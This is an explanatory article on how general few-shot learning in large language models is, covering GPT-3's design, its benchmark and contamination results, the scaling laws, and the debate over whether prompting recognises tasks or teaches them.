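# How general is few-shot learning in large language models? Evidence and competing claims since GPT-3

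## Few-shot learning and three meanings of "general"

In work on large language models, few-shot learning means getting a model to perform a task by placing a handful of worked examples in its input, with no further training. The practice drew wide attention after Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported on GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could translate, answer trivia questions and do short sums once its input showed what was wanted. Some readers saw this as an early form of general-purpose intelligence, while others thought the system was matching its input against patterns in an enormous body of text. The two sides have argued ever since, often using the same words to mean different things.

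### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, or single characters such as punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. According to Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is in effect asking which words tend to follow that phrase in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer both to that question and to the question of who first walked on the Moon.

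The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining begins with random weights. An algorithm runs the model over a large body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and nudges the weights so that the right token would have received a higher probability. For a text of N tokens, the algorithm is reducing the loss:

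L = −(1/N) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the average error of the model's next-token predictions, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The training procedure does not label passages by task, such as translation or quiz.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of a particular task, which changes its weights again. In 2020 this was the standard way to make a language model useful, and it typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

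GPT-3, like most language models since, is a transformer. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step lets each position draw in information from earlier positions, in proportions that the model computes afresh for each text. A second step processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, which for GPT-3 was 2,048. Attention lets a prompt work as a set of instructions. The weights stay fixed, but the flow of information between positions varies with the text, so an example near the top of a prompt can alter the prediction at the bottom.

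### One task, three prompts

A demonstration is a worked example of a task, input plus correct output, inside the prompt. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as would fit in the context window (few-shot), typically 10 to 100. For the task of naming capitals, shortened versions of the three prompts might look like this:

| Setting | Prompt |
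|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Name the capital of each country. Kenya → |
| One-shot | Name the capital of each country. France → Paris; Kenya → |
| Few-shot | Name the capital of each country. France → Paris; Japan → Tokyo; Peru → Lima; Kenya → |

The right continuation is "Nairobi" in all three. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give the general form. Let C be the instruction together with the demonstrations, x the query (here Kenya) and Y the set of candidate answers. The model M scores each candidate, and the prediction is the one with the highest score:

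ŷ = argmax f_M(y, C, x), over all y in Y

Moving from the first row of the table to the last changes C but none of M's weights. The name "few-shot learning" can be confusing because elsewhere in machine learning it usually refers to methods that adjust a model's parameters using very few examples. Here, the examples also have no effect on a zero-shot question asked later. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the parameters stay frozen while a deployed model generates text, and that most designs have no long-term memory to write to.

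In-context learning is a broader term than few-shot learning and covers any improvement on a task that comes from the contents of the prompt. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) includes every case in which earlier text helps a model predict later text, even working out what a pronoun refers to. By this definition, few-shot learning is one fairly narrow kind of in-context learning, alongside learning from instructions, explanations and role play.

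None of the demonstrations in the capitals prompt mentions Nairobi, so that fact has to come from pretraining. The demonstrations can only show that the prompt asks for Kenya's capital, rather than its currency or highest mountain. In an example from Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, a prompt assigns the label 1 to pictures of dogs and 2 to pictures of cats. These labels are arbitrary, so the model can learn them only from the prompt. The two prompts have the same format, and a correct answer to either would count as a few-shot success.

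### From recognising a task to learning one

In discussing the limitations of their work, Brown and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or identified tasks it had picked up in training, and they described a spectrum between the two. At one end, the training text already contains demonstrations from the same distribution as the test, such as lists of countries and capitals in the same layout as the prompt. Next comes a known task in a new format, perhaps with arrows between the pairs when the web mostly puts them in tables. Further along, the model adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering, and at the far end it learns a skill from scratch.

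"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" predicts that how much GPT-3 learns from the prompt, rather than from pretraining, will vary by task. It says translation must be learned during pretraining, and conjectures, without measurements, that unscrambling words and defining nonsense words are especially likely to be learned from the prompt. The paper adds that it is also unclear which skills humans learn from scratch.

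Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that cover both learning and recognition. They called the overall arrangement meta-learning. In its outer loop, pretraining, the model develops a broad set of skills and pattern-recognition abilities. In its inner loop, in-context learning, it uses them to "rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task". They explain in a footnote that their terms take no side on whether the model learns new tasks or recognises old patterns, and that "'meta-learning' is intended to encompass both possibilities". The word "learners" in the paper's title is therefore not a claim that GPT-3 acquired new skills from its prompts.

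Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, later gave the two processes their current names, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it could already do. In task learning, it works out from them a rule it did not already have. Experiments that put wrong or arbitrary answers in the demonstrations can partly separate the two.

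The boundary is less sharp than the names suggest. Suppose the prompt is "France → siraP; Japan → oykoT; Peru → amiL; Kenya →". The answer is "iboriaN", Kenya's capital spelled backwards. Capitals and backwards words are both common on the web, but probably very few pages combine them in this way. This could be called a new task or two old tasks in a row. No widely used definition of novelty settles the question, and much of the later disagreement is about cases like this.

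### Breadth, novelty and trajectory

Three separate claims go under the word "general" in this debate.

The claim of breadth is that one model can do many tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* rests largely on this claim. They contrast earlier systems that diagnosed infections or played chess with newer models that handle many topics, tasks, languages and kinds of media. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they sort the evidence into three tiers, which are adequate conversation, olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary science, and they hold that current models have met the first two.

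Good results on many unrelated tasks from a single set of weights are evidence for breadth. Success on only a few families of tasks would be evidence against it, as would scores that vanish once testers remove contamination (test questions or answers that were in the training data). Breadth doesn't depend on where the skill came from, so a model that learned all its tasks in pretraining and could learn nothing from a prompt would still fully satisfy this claim.

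Novelty is the claim that a model can learn tasks absent from its training. Before GPT-3 existed, François Chollet (2019) explained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* why breadth cannot establish novelty. He argued that a developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill at a known task, so adding known tasks to the test only gives the developer more tasks to train for. Chollet ranked systems by how far they generalise: local generalisation handles new examples of a known task, broad generalisation handles unforeseen situations within a wide domain, and extreme generalisation handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a response to Chen and colleagues, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro similarly object that success on many benchmarks does not establish transfer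 to new situations. This reasoning is valid, but it does not refute claims of breadth, and the two sides could agree on every score and still disagree about the conclusion.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig extend their argument from breadth to novelty. They argue that in-context learning extends a model's range from tasks seen in the training text to any task a user can describe, including ones "the designers never envisioned". But a task the designers never envisioned can still appear somewhere in hundreds of billions of tokens of training text. Chollet's stricter standard requires situations that are new to both the system and its developers, and the designers' surprise is evidence only that a task was new to the developers. Better evidence would be success on a task constructed so that its rule appears nowhere in training, with accuracy rising as demonstrations supply the rule. If a model does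 a familiar task well but fails when a single rule changes, that counts against novelty, unless the failure comes from something incidental, such as how the text splits into tokens.

The third claim, trajectory, is that scaling up this method will lead to general intelligence. Current models' results on tests of novelty don't settle this claim, because models that fail may still be improving and models that do well may have stopped. Brown and colleagues had mixed views. When other researchers wrote that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", they replied that it still looked promising, citing GPT-3's gains on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Yet they also expected pure prediction to hit limits, because the training objective gives every token equal importance, useful systems may need to pursue goals as well as predict, and text alone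 leaves out a great deal about the physical world. They suggested learning the training objective from people, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adding images.

So a test of trajectory has to define what "this method" includes. If model size and data grow while the method stays the same, steady gains on unfamiliar tasks would support the claim and a plateau would count against it. Progress that arrives together with a new ingredient is harder to interpret. Brown and colleagues described such additions as a different approach. Shanahan, by contrast, argued that a model fine-tuned on human preferences is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, slightly skewed. On the first view, later gains from reinforcement learning show that scaling prediction was not enough, while on the second they are further progress by the same method.

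### Two senses of "pattern matching"

Sceptics usually reply to all three claims that the model is only matching patterns, a phrase as vague as "general". *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses it to mean retrieving responses seen in training based on surface features, rather than adapting flexibly. A model that answered "Nairobi" merely because the word often appears near "Kenya" would be matching patterns in this sense.

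A pattern can also be an abstract rule. Shanahan gives a prompt in which "brink, brank" leads to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" to "spluffy", followed by "crick, crack". The correct completion is "cruck". The rule is XiY, XaY → XuY, where X and Y can be any strings, so the model cannot find the answer by recalling a stored phrase. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) extends the idea beyond language to sequences of numbers or arbitrary tokens, including points on a sine curve that the model has to continue.

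The abstract rule in the "cruck" prompt is familiar, however, even though the strings are not. English has drink, drank, drunk and sink, sank, sunk, and Shanahan points out that series of items all following one pattern are common in human writing. Completing the prompt is therefore still task recognition, at a higher level of abstraction.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, treat the two senses as ends of a continuum from fixed idioms such as "kick the bucket" to bare sentence templates. They replaced most content words in various passages with nonsense and asked models to translate the result into English. In one unpublished text, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", close to the original's "a second chair", which surface matching of whole phrases cannot do. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas chose the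 detailed cases as illustrations, and some translations were wrong. For example, a post about Dutch breakfast bacon became a question about the flavouring MSG, though the model still recovered the situation of a shopper wondering whether something from the grocery is safe to eat.

Sceptics most often cite models' sensitivity to surface details as evidence, but people show it too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. Turning around does not change the compass direction of any landmark, but people answered such questions correctly 64% of the time when the landmark was a distant place and 58% when it was something nearby, such as a painting. Many models had trouble with the same items. Two of the strongest models,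 DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87% on the whole test, compared with 71% for people, and their errors looked less human. Uneven performance across problems of the same form is therefore weak evidence against generality until people have been tested on the same problems.

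## What the GPT-3 paper built and measured

Brown and colleagues trained eight language models of nearly identical design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and ran the same tests on each to see how few-shot performance changes with size. The largest, the one people usually mean by GPT-3, had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type.

### Architecture

GPT-3 uses the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, with one change. GPT-2 uses dense attention, where each position can draw on all earlier positions. GPT-3 saves computation by alternating dense layers with layers of banded sparse attention, where each position can draw only on nearby positions. Since the architecture changed so little, GPT-3's advantage over GPT-2 came mainly from a larger model and more text.

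The full-size model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so each layer represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. Each layer has 96 attention heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel. All eight models have a context window of 2,048 tokens.

The number of layers and the width account for almost all of the 175 billion parameters. The attention step in each layer uses four square grids of weights, each with width × width entries. The second step stretches each list to four times its length and then shrinks it back, which takes two grids of 4 × width² entries. That makes 12 × width² weights per layer, and for the whole stack:

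12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion

Most of the remaining weights form a table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. None of these weights is reserved for translation, arithmetic or any other task.

### Training text and computing power

Each model trained on 300 billion tokens from five collections.

| Collection | Share of training mix | Size (billions of tokens) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
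| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 | 3.4 |

Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes. They removed near-duplicates and used a classifier that favoured pages resembling curated text. They sampled more often from the collections they considered higher in quality, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. About 93% of the words were English.

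Nobody can read this much text, so the claim that a task is missing from it has to rest on automated searches or on a judgement of what people are likely to have written.

The computing power for training follows from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes as a common approximation. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. Brown and colleagues give a total of 3.14 × 10²³ operations for training GPT-3, using the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing a million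 billion operations per second would need about ten years to complete them.

GPT-3 was a very large model trained on relatively little text, which later work found to be a poor way to divide the computing budget. This choice followed Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that larger models learn more from each token and that training should stop well before the loss levels off. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters needs 3.7 to 4.2 trillion tokens, at least twelve times what GPT-3 received. Their rule works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had about 1.7. Under that rule, GPT-3's computing budget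 would go to a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% with five demonstrations and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. But Chinchilla used nearly twice as much computing power as GPT-3, so only part of that gap comes from dividing computing power better between parameters and tokens. Gopher is the fairer comparison. It has 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same computing power as Chinchilla, but on only 300 billion tokens, and it scored 60.0%.

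According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemma 2, whose 9-billion-parameter version was trained on 8 trillion tokens, nearly 900 per parameter. GPT-3's failures are weak evidence about the limits of text prediction, since the same method could have produced a better model in 2020 on the same training budget.

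### Scoring

For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew K demonstrations at random, usually from the task's own training set, and placed them before the question. K was 32 for the SuperGLUE language tests, 64 for trivia and 100 for word puzzles. Larger values usually, but not always, improved scores. Where a task had a separate development set (labelled questions reserved for tuning), they tried several values of K on it and used the best for the final test, so some few-shot scores depended slightly on labelled examples that never appeared in the prompt.

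GPT-3 did not have to write anything in multiple-choice tests. Software placed each option after the prompt and calculated how probable the model found it. Longer options are at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole, so for most tasks the comparison used an average per token. For an option y with n tokens:

score(y) = (1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

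Three datasets used a different correction, which divides the probability of the option after the real question by its probability after the bare word "Answer":

P(y | prompt) / P(y | "Answer:")

This lowers the score of phrases that would be likely after any question. Brown and colleagues chose it for those datasets because it raised results on the development sets.

With this kind of scoring, the model cannot give an irrelevant reply, and random guessing scores 50% on a test with two options. A multiple-choice score therefore means little until one subtracts the score expected from guessing. For open questions, GPT-3 generated text, and the score was either the share of exact matches or a measure of overlap with a reference answer, such as F1 for reading comprehension and BLEU for translation.

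### Results on existing benchmarks

The tests covered more than two dozen existing datasets. This selection shows how widely the results varied. The CoQA and DROP rows give F1 scores, and the others give accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
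| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| HellaSwag (endings of stories and instructions) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

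The trivia result attracted attention because the earlier system that scored 68.0% could look up passages in a store of 21 million documents, while GPT-3 relied only on its weights. On Natural Questions, which tests finer details from Wikipedia, GPT-3 did worse than even a fine-tuned model with no access to documents, which scored 36.6%.

SuperGLUE averages scores on eight language-understanding tasks. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT-Large, a much smaller model from 2018, had scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on the benchmark's 125,000 training examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3's scores varied widely across tasks. It reached 92.0% on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, but 49.4% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50% on WiC. Brown and colleagues tried several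 other phrasings of WiC, and none worked well.

GPT-3 had similar trouble with ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing gives about 33%, and GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% in the test's three rounds. The third score is clearly better than chance, since the estimated standard deviation was 1.2 points. Every smaller model stayed near 33%. Brown and colleagues suggest that comparing two pieces of text may be hard for a model that reads only from left to right and cannot return to the first piece after seeing the second. They did not test this by training a model that reads in both directions.

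These results support the claim that GPT-3's few-shot ability is broad, though it has large gaps. A single set of weights came close to specialised systems on some tasks, beat them on others and did no better than guessing on a few.

The differences between the columns offer evidence on whether demonstrations help the model recognize a task or learn it. On WebQuestions, 64 demonstrations nearly tripled the score even though, as in the capitals prompt, they could not supply the missing facts and only showed what kind of answer was expected. The effect is clearer in translation from Romanian to English, where a single demonstration raised the BLEU score from 19.9 to 38.6, although nobody could learn Romanian from one pair of sentences.

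In LAMBADA, the third case, the missing word always ends a sentence, but the passage alone doesn't indicate this, so a language model may predict a word that continues the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises, so the demonstrations showed that exactly one word was missing. Few-shot accuracy was 86.4% with the blanks. Without them it was 77.8%, barely above the zero-shot score. The smallest model scored 42.7% zero-shot but only 22.0% few-shot with the blanks, so only the larger models could make use of the format.

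### Tests of adaptation

Most of these benchmarks test familiar tasks such as question answering and translation. Brown and colleagues therefore devised more tasks to test whether GPT-3 could calculate on the spot or pick up an unusual pattern from the prompt.

#### Arithmetic

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on ten sets of 2,000 random arithmetic problems, written as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and accepted only exact answers. Few-shot scores fell steeply as the numbers grew longer.

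| Operation | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 80.2% | 25–26% | 9–10% |
| Subtraction | 98.9% | 94.2% | 25–26% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 also solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of problems that combined two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5). The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit sums and fewer than 10% of the other problems.

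To find out whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their test, written with symbols or with words such as "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. The model also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation.

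The search makes it very unlikely that GPT-3 got its three-digit scores by recalling those exact strings. It would not have found the same sums in other layouts, such as columns of figures in a table. It also did not cover two-digit addition, where GPT-3's score was perfect. Memorisation is most plausible there because only 10,000 such problems exist.

GPT-3's addition accuracy also falls faster as numbers get longer than would be expected from a general method applied with occasional slips. If GPT-3 added column by column with the same chance of an error in each column, its 80.2% accuracy on three digits would imply about 75% on four digits and 69% on five, far above the actual scores. Part of the drop may come from how the tokenizer splits longer numbers. The paper's data cannot distinguish this explanation from a method that works only on short numbers. Later experiments that changed the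 rules of arithmetic, for example by using another number base, address the question more directly.

#### Scrambled words

In five other tasks, GPT-3 had to recover a common English word from a distorted version. Each test used the 10,000 most frequent words of 5 to 14 letters, and the few-shot prompts contained 100 demonstrations. Scores are percentages.

| Task | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
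|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the letters back into place | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first and last letters fixed | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

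Brown and colleagues regard this as evidence that GPT-3 learned the tasks from the examples in the prompt. It could hardly do them with an instruction alone, and such artificial puzzles are unlikely to be common in web text, although they could not confirm the second point. The tasks are also harder for GPT-3 than they look, because a token usually covers a large part of a word and the model does not receive the individual letters as input.

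The improvement from left to right is weaker evidence of task learning than it appears. GPT-3 also improved greatly on WebQuestions and Romanian translation when given demonstrations, but those demonstrations only brought out abilities it already had. The same could be true here. The web is full of misspelled words, so learning to predict the text that follows them gives a model some practice at recognizing distorted words. The demonstrations might then only show GPT-3 that it should write the word correctly.

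The result for reversed words is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-3 learned the tasks from examples. Reversal has the simplest rule of the five tasks and only one possible answer, whereas an anagram can require a search through possible words. If GPT-3 could generally work out rules from examples, 100 examples should have been plenty, yet it got fewer than one word in 200 right. The way text is split into tokens may explain this failure. Inserted symbols break a word into separate letters, which the model can then process individually, while a reversed word splits into unfamiliar fragments. That would explain why symbol removal was the easiest task and reversal the hardest, but it would also mean that the scores partly measure how the text divides into tokens.

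#### Analogies, invented words and news

GPT-3 also answered 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A typical question asks which pair of words has the same relationship as "audacious" and "boldness" (the answer is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy"). GPT-3 scored 53.7% zero-shot, 59.1% one-shot and 65.2% few-shot. Guessing would score 20%, and college applicants averaged 57%. The word pairs may be new to a model, but the type of question is familiar from decades of exam preparation, so the result is better evidence of broad verbal knowledge than of learning a new task.

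The test with invented words comes closest to testing GPT-3 on something that was certainly absent from its training text, although using a word according to its definition was not a new skill. The prompt defined a made-up word and asked for a sentence using it. A person wrote the first of the six answers, about a small furry animal called a "whatpu", to show what the task was, and GPT-3 wrote the other five. All five were plausible, though one was slightly odd. "Screeg" meant to swing a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", using a past tense that the prompt had not supplied. Brown and colleagues produced the examples in one sitting and discarded none, so they did not select the best attempts. But five sentences, without a scoring rule or a comparison with smaller models, cannot show how reliable the ability was.

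In another test, about 80 people per model read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately poor model and 52% of the time about GPT-3's, where guessing would give 50%. Here too, the prompts contained examples, three real articles that indicated which kind of text to produce. Without them, GPT-3 often continued a headline as if it were a tweet and added replies.

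### The contamination audit

Many benchmarks are on the web or draw their material from it, so text collected from the web for training may include the test questions. Before training, Brown and colleagues tried to remove such text by searching for any 13-word sequence that also occurred in a test and cutting out each match with the text around it. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. They discovered this only after training, and retraining would have cost too much.

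The researchers then measured the overlap that remained. They flagged a test question as potentially contaminated if it shared a sequence of words with any training document. The sequence was 8 to 13 words long for most datasets, 7 for the task of removing inserted symbols, and 2 for the other scrambling tasks. They then tested GPT-3 again on only the questions that had not been flagged. A clear fall in the score would suggest that familiar questions had inflated the original result.

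This strict test covered the whole text collection, including the parts of Common Crawl that GPT-3 never reached in training. It flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks. Removing the flagged questions hardly changed most scores. On LAMBADA, for example, 2,209 of 5,153 passages overlapped with the training text, and accuracy was 86.0% on the rest, compared with 86.4% on the full set.

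Brown and colleagues examined the suspicious cases by hand. More than 90% of the questions in three reading-comprehension datasets overlapped with the training data, but in every match they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions or answers. Most matches in the scrambled-word tests were palindromes such as "kayak" and other trivial cases. They left out several Wikipedia-based tests and a children's book test because the training data contained almost all of their text.

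The paper marks two results with an asterisk because they remained in doubt. One is for the Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The training data contained 132 of the 273 schemas, although in a different format from the test. GPT-3 scored 88.6% on the full set and 86.2% on the schemas that did not overlap with the training data. The other is for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, where GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the overlapping questions and 79.3% on the others. A model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because the overlapping questions were easier, rather than from memorisation. They said they could not prove this.

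The clean questions in some dataset could also happen to be easier than the rest, which would hide a real effect of memorisation. Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely to have happened across so many benchmarks, and the consistency of the results supports that view. The comparison means very little for a few datasets because so few of their questions were clean, for example only 38 of the 7,353 in QuAC, a test based on dialogues.

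The audit is reassuring about the breadth of GPT-3's abilities, because copied test questions cannot explain most of its scores. It would miss a question that appeared in the training data in paraphrase or in another language, but such cases would have to be very common to change the overall result. The audit shows much less about whether the tasks were new to GPT-3, because it looked for copies of particular questions and not for other examples of the same task. Every question in a pronoun test could count as clean even if the training data contained thousands of other pronoun puzzles.

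### Stated limitations

Brown and colleagues list weaknesses that the benchmark scores do not fully reflect. In longer passages, GPT-3 repeated itself, lost coherence and sometimes contradicted earlier statements. They also noticed informally that it struggled with everyday physics questions, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. GPT-3 had beaten the best earlier system on PIQA, a test of physical knowledge, but that ability does not seem to have carried over to simple questions on the same subject.

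Other problems were common to most neural networks at the time. The model's answers were hard to explain, its confidence was not a reliable guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, and it reproduced stereotypes from its training text. Its size also made it expensive and inconvenient to run.

Brown and colleagues started from the observation that a person can usually pick up a new language task from a short instruction or a couple of examples. They considered one-shot and sometimes zero-shot results the fairest comparison with human performance, but GPT-3's best results mostly came with dozens of demonstrations. Although it needed few examples in the prompt, it had processed far more text in pretraining than anyone reads in a lifetime.

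## Reading the scaling curves: early predictions and what became of them

In 2020, people could use two kinds of scaling curve to predict what a larger GPT-3 would do. Loss fell very regularly as model size, data or computing power increased, while task scores changed less regularly with model size. Much of the early disagreement was about which kind of curve to trust, and we can now check some of the forecasts.

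### The power law of loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls as a power law of model size, of data and of computing power, provided the other two are not in short supply. For computing power C, with C₀ a constant, the law is:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 11%, so a thousandfold increase cuts it by 29%, and halving it takes about a millionfold increase. The loss falls slowly but predictably, following a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The shape of the network hardly affects the loss. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, stayed a roughly constant amount above the loss on text like the training data and fell along with it.

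Brown and colleagues extended the line by two orders of magnitude in computing power and saw at most a slight departure from it.

The line has to level off somewhere, because no model can predict every word a person will write. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own laws would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Hoffmann and colleagues later built a floor into their formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

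L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain on their text with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. For GPT-3, the parameter term is about 0.06 and the data term about 0.25, so by this formula, limited training data added about four times as much to its loss as limited size did.

### Smooth loss, uneven scores

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are routine. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) imagines two models predicting a sentence about a woman named Janelle eating ice cream. One model guesses at random between "he" and "she", and the other always chooses correctly. Any reader would notice the difference, yet it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Kaplan and colleagues gave a similar warning, comparing loss to economic growth, which is smooth in total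 but can't be used to identify the technologies behind it.

GPT-3's task scores were much less regular. Trivia scores rose steadily with model size, while scores on arithmetic and on ANLI, a difficult inference test, barely improved until the largest models. Brown and colleagues also averaged 42 benchmarks and found that few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy. They took this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, though they cautioned that the average was not a rigorous benchmark.

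Lukas Finnveden re-examined the average in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). Ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic tests, more than in any other category, so the sudden improvement in arithmetic had a disproportionate effect on the average. When Finnveden gave each category equal weight, the few-shot curve sped up much less at the end. All categories except arithmetic, scrambled words and ANLI improved at similar rates.

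### The dispute of 2020

Gwern regarded GPT-3 as strong evidence for the scaling hypothesis. The strong form of the hypothesis is that sophisticated behaviour will emerge if researchers take an architecture that scales, such as the transformer, and simply train larger networks on more data. The behaviour would emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on many different problems.

Two observations persuaded Gwern: GPT-3 could learn from its prompt although nobody had designed it to, and the loss curve had not bent. He had expected returns to falter by about 100 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was well past that. He also proposed a mechanism. A small network can rely on memorised fragments and surface features, but memorising every sum on the web eventually takes more capacity than storing a procedure for addition, so training comes to favour the procedure. With enough slightly different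 tasks in the data, the same pressure would favour a general method for working out tasks from context. This was conjecture, since Gwern had no measurements of what happened inside GPT-3. He also acknowledged that he knew of no quantitative prediction of when the ability would appear.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who worked in machine learning, reached a very different conclusion in a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". If GPT-3 learned tasks from its prompt, its scores should keep rising as demonstrations accumulate. But the paper had dozens of plots of scores against model size and only two against the number of demonstrations. In one of them, for the SuperGLUE language tests, the first demonstration helped and the rest added little. The other, for removing inserted symbols from words, showed larger models gaining more from each demonstration, and nostalgebraist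 found it more impressive. The arithmetic tests seemed especially badly chosen. They used 50 demonstrations, and a model that can already add learns nothing from the fiftieth sum that it could not have learned from the first few. (nostalgebraist suggested trying invented kinds of arithmetic instead.)

In the comments, the argument turned to the paper's appendix, which plots results on every task for all eight model sizes. nostalgebraist thought many of the few-shot curves had mostly flattened out by 175 billion parameters, including those for WiC, ANLI and most of the reading tests. Others, such as BoolQ, CB and WSC, were too noisy to interpret, and a few, such as COPA and translation, looked more promising.

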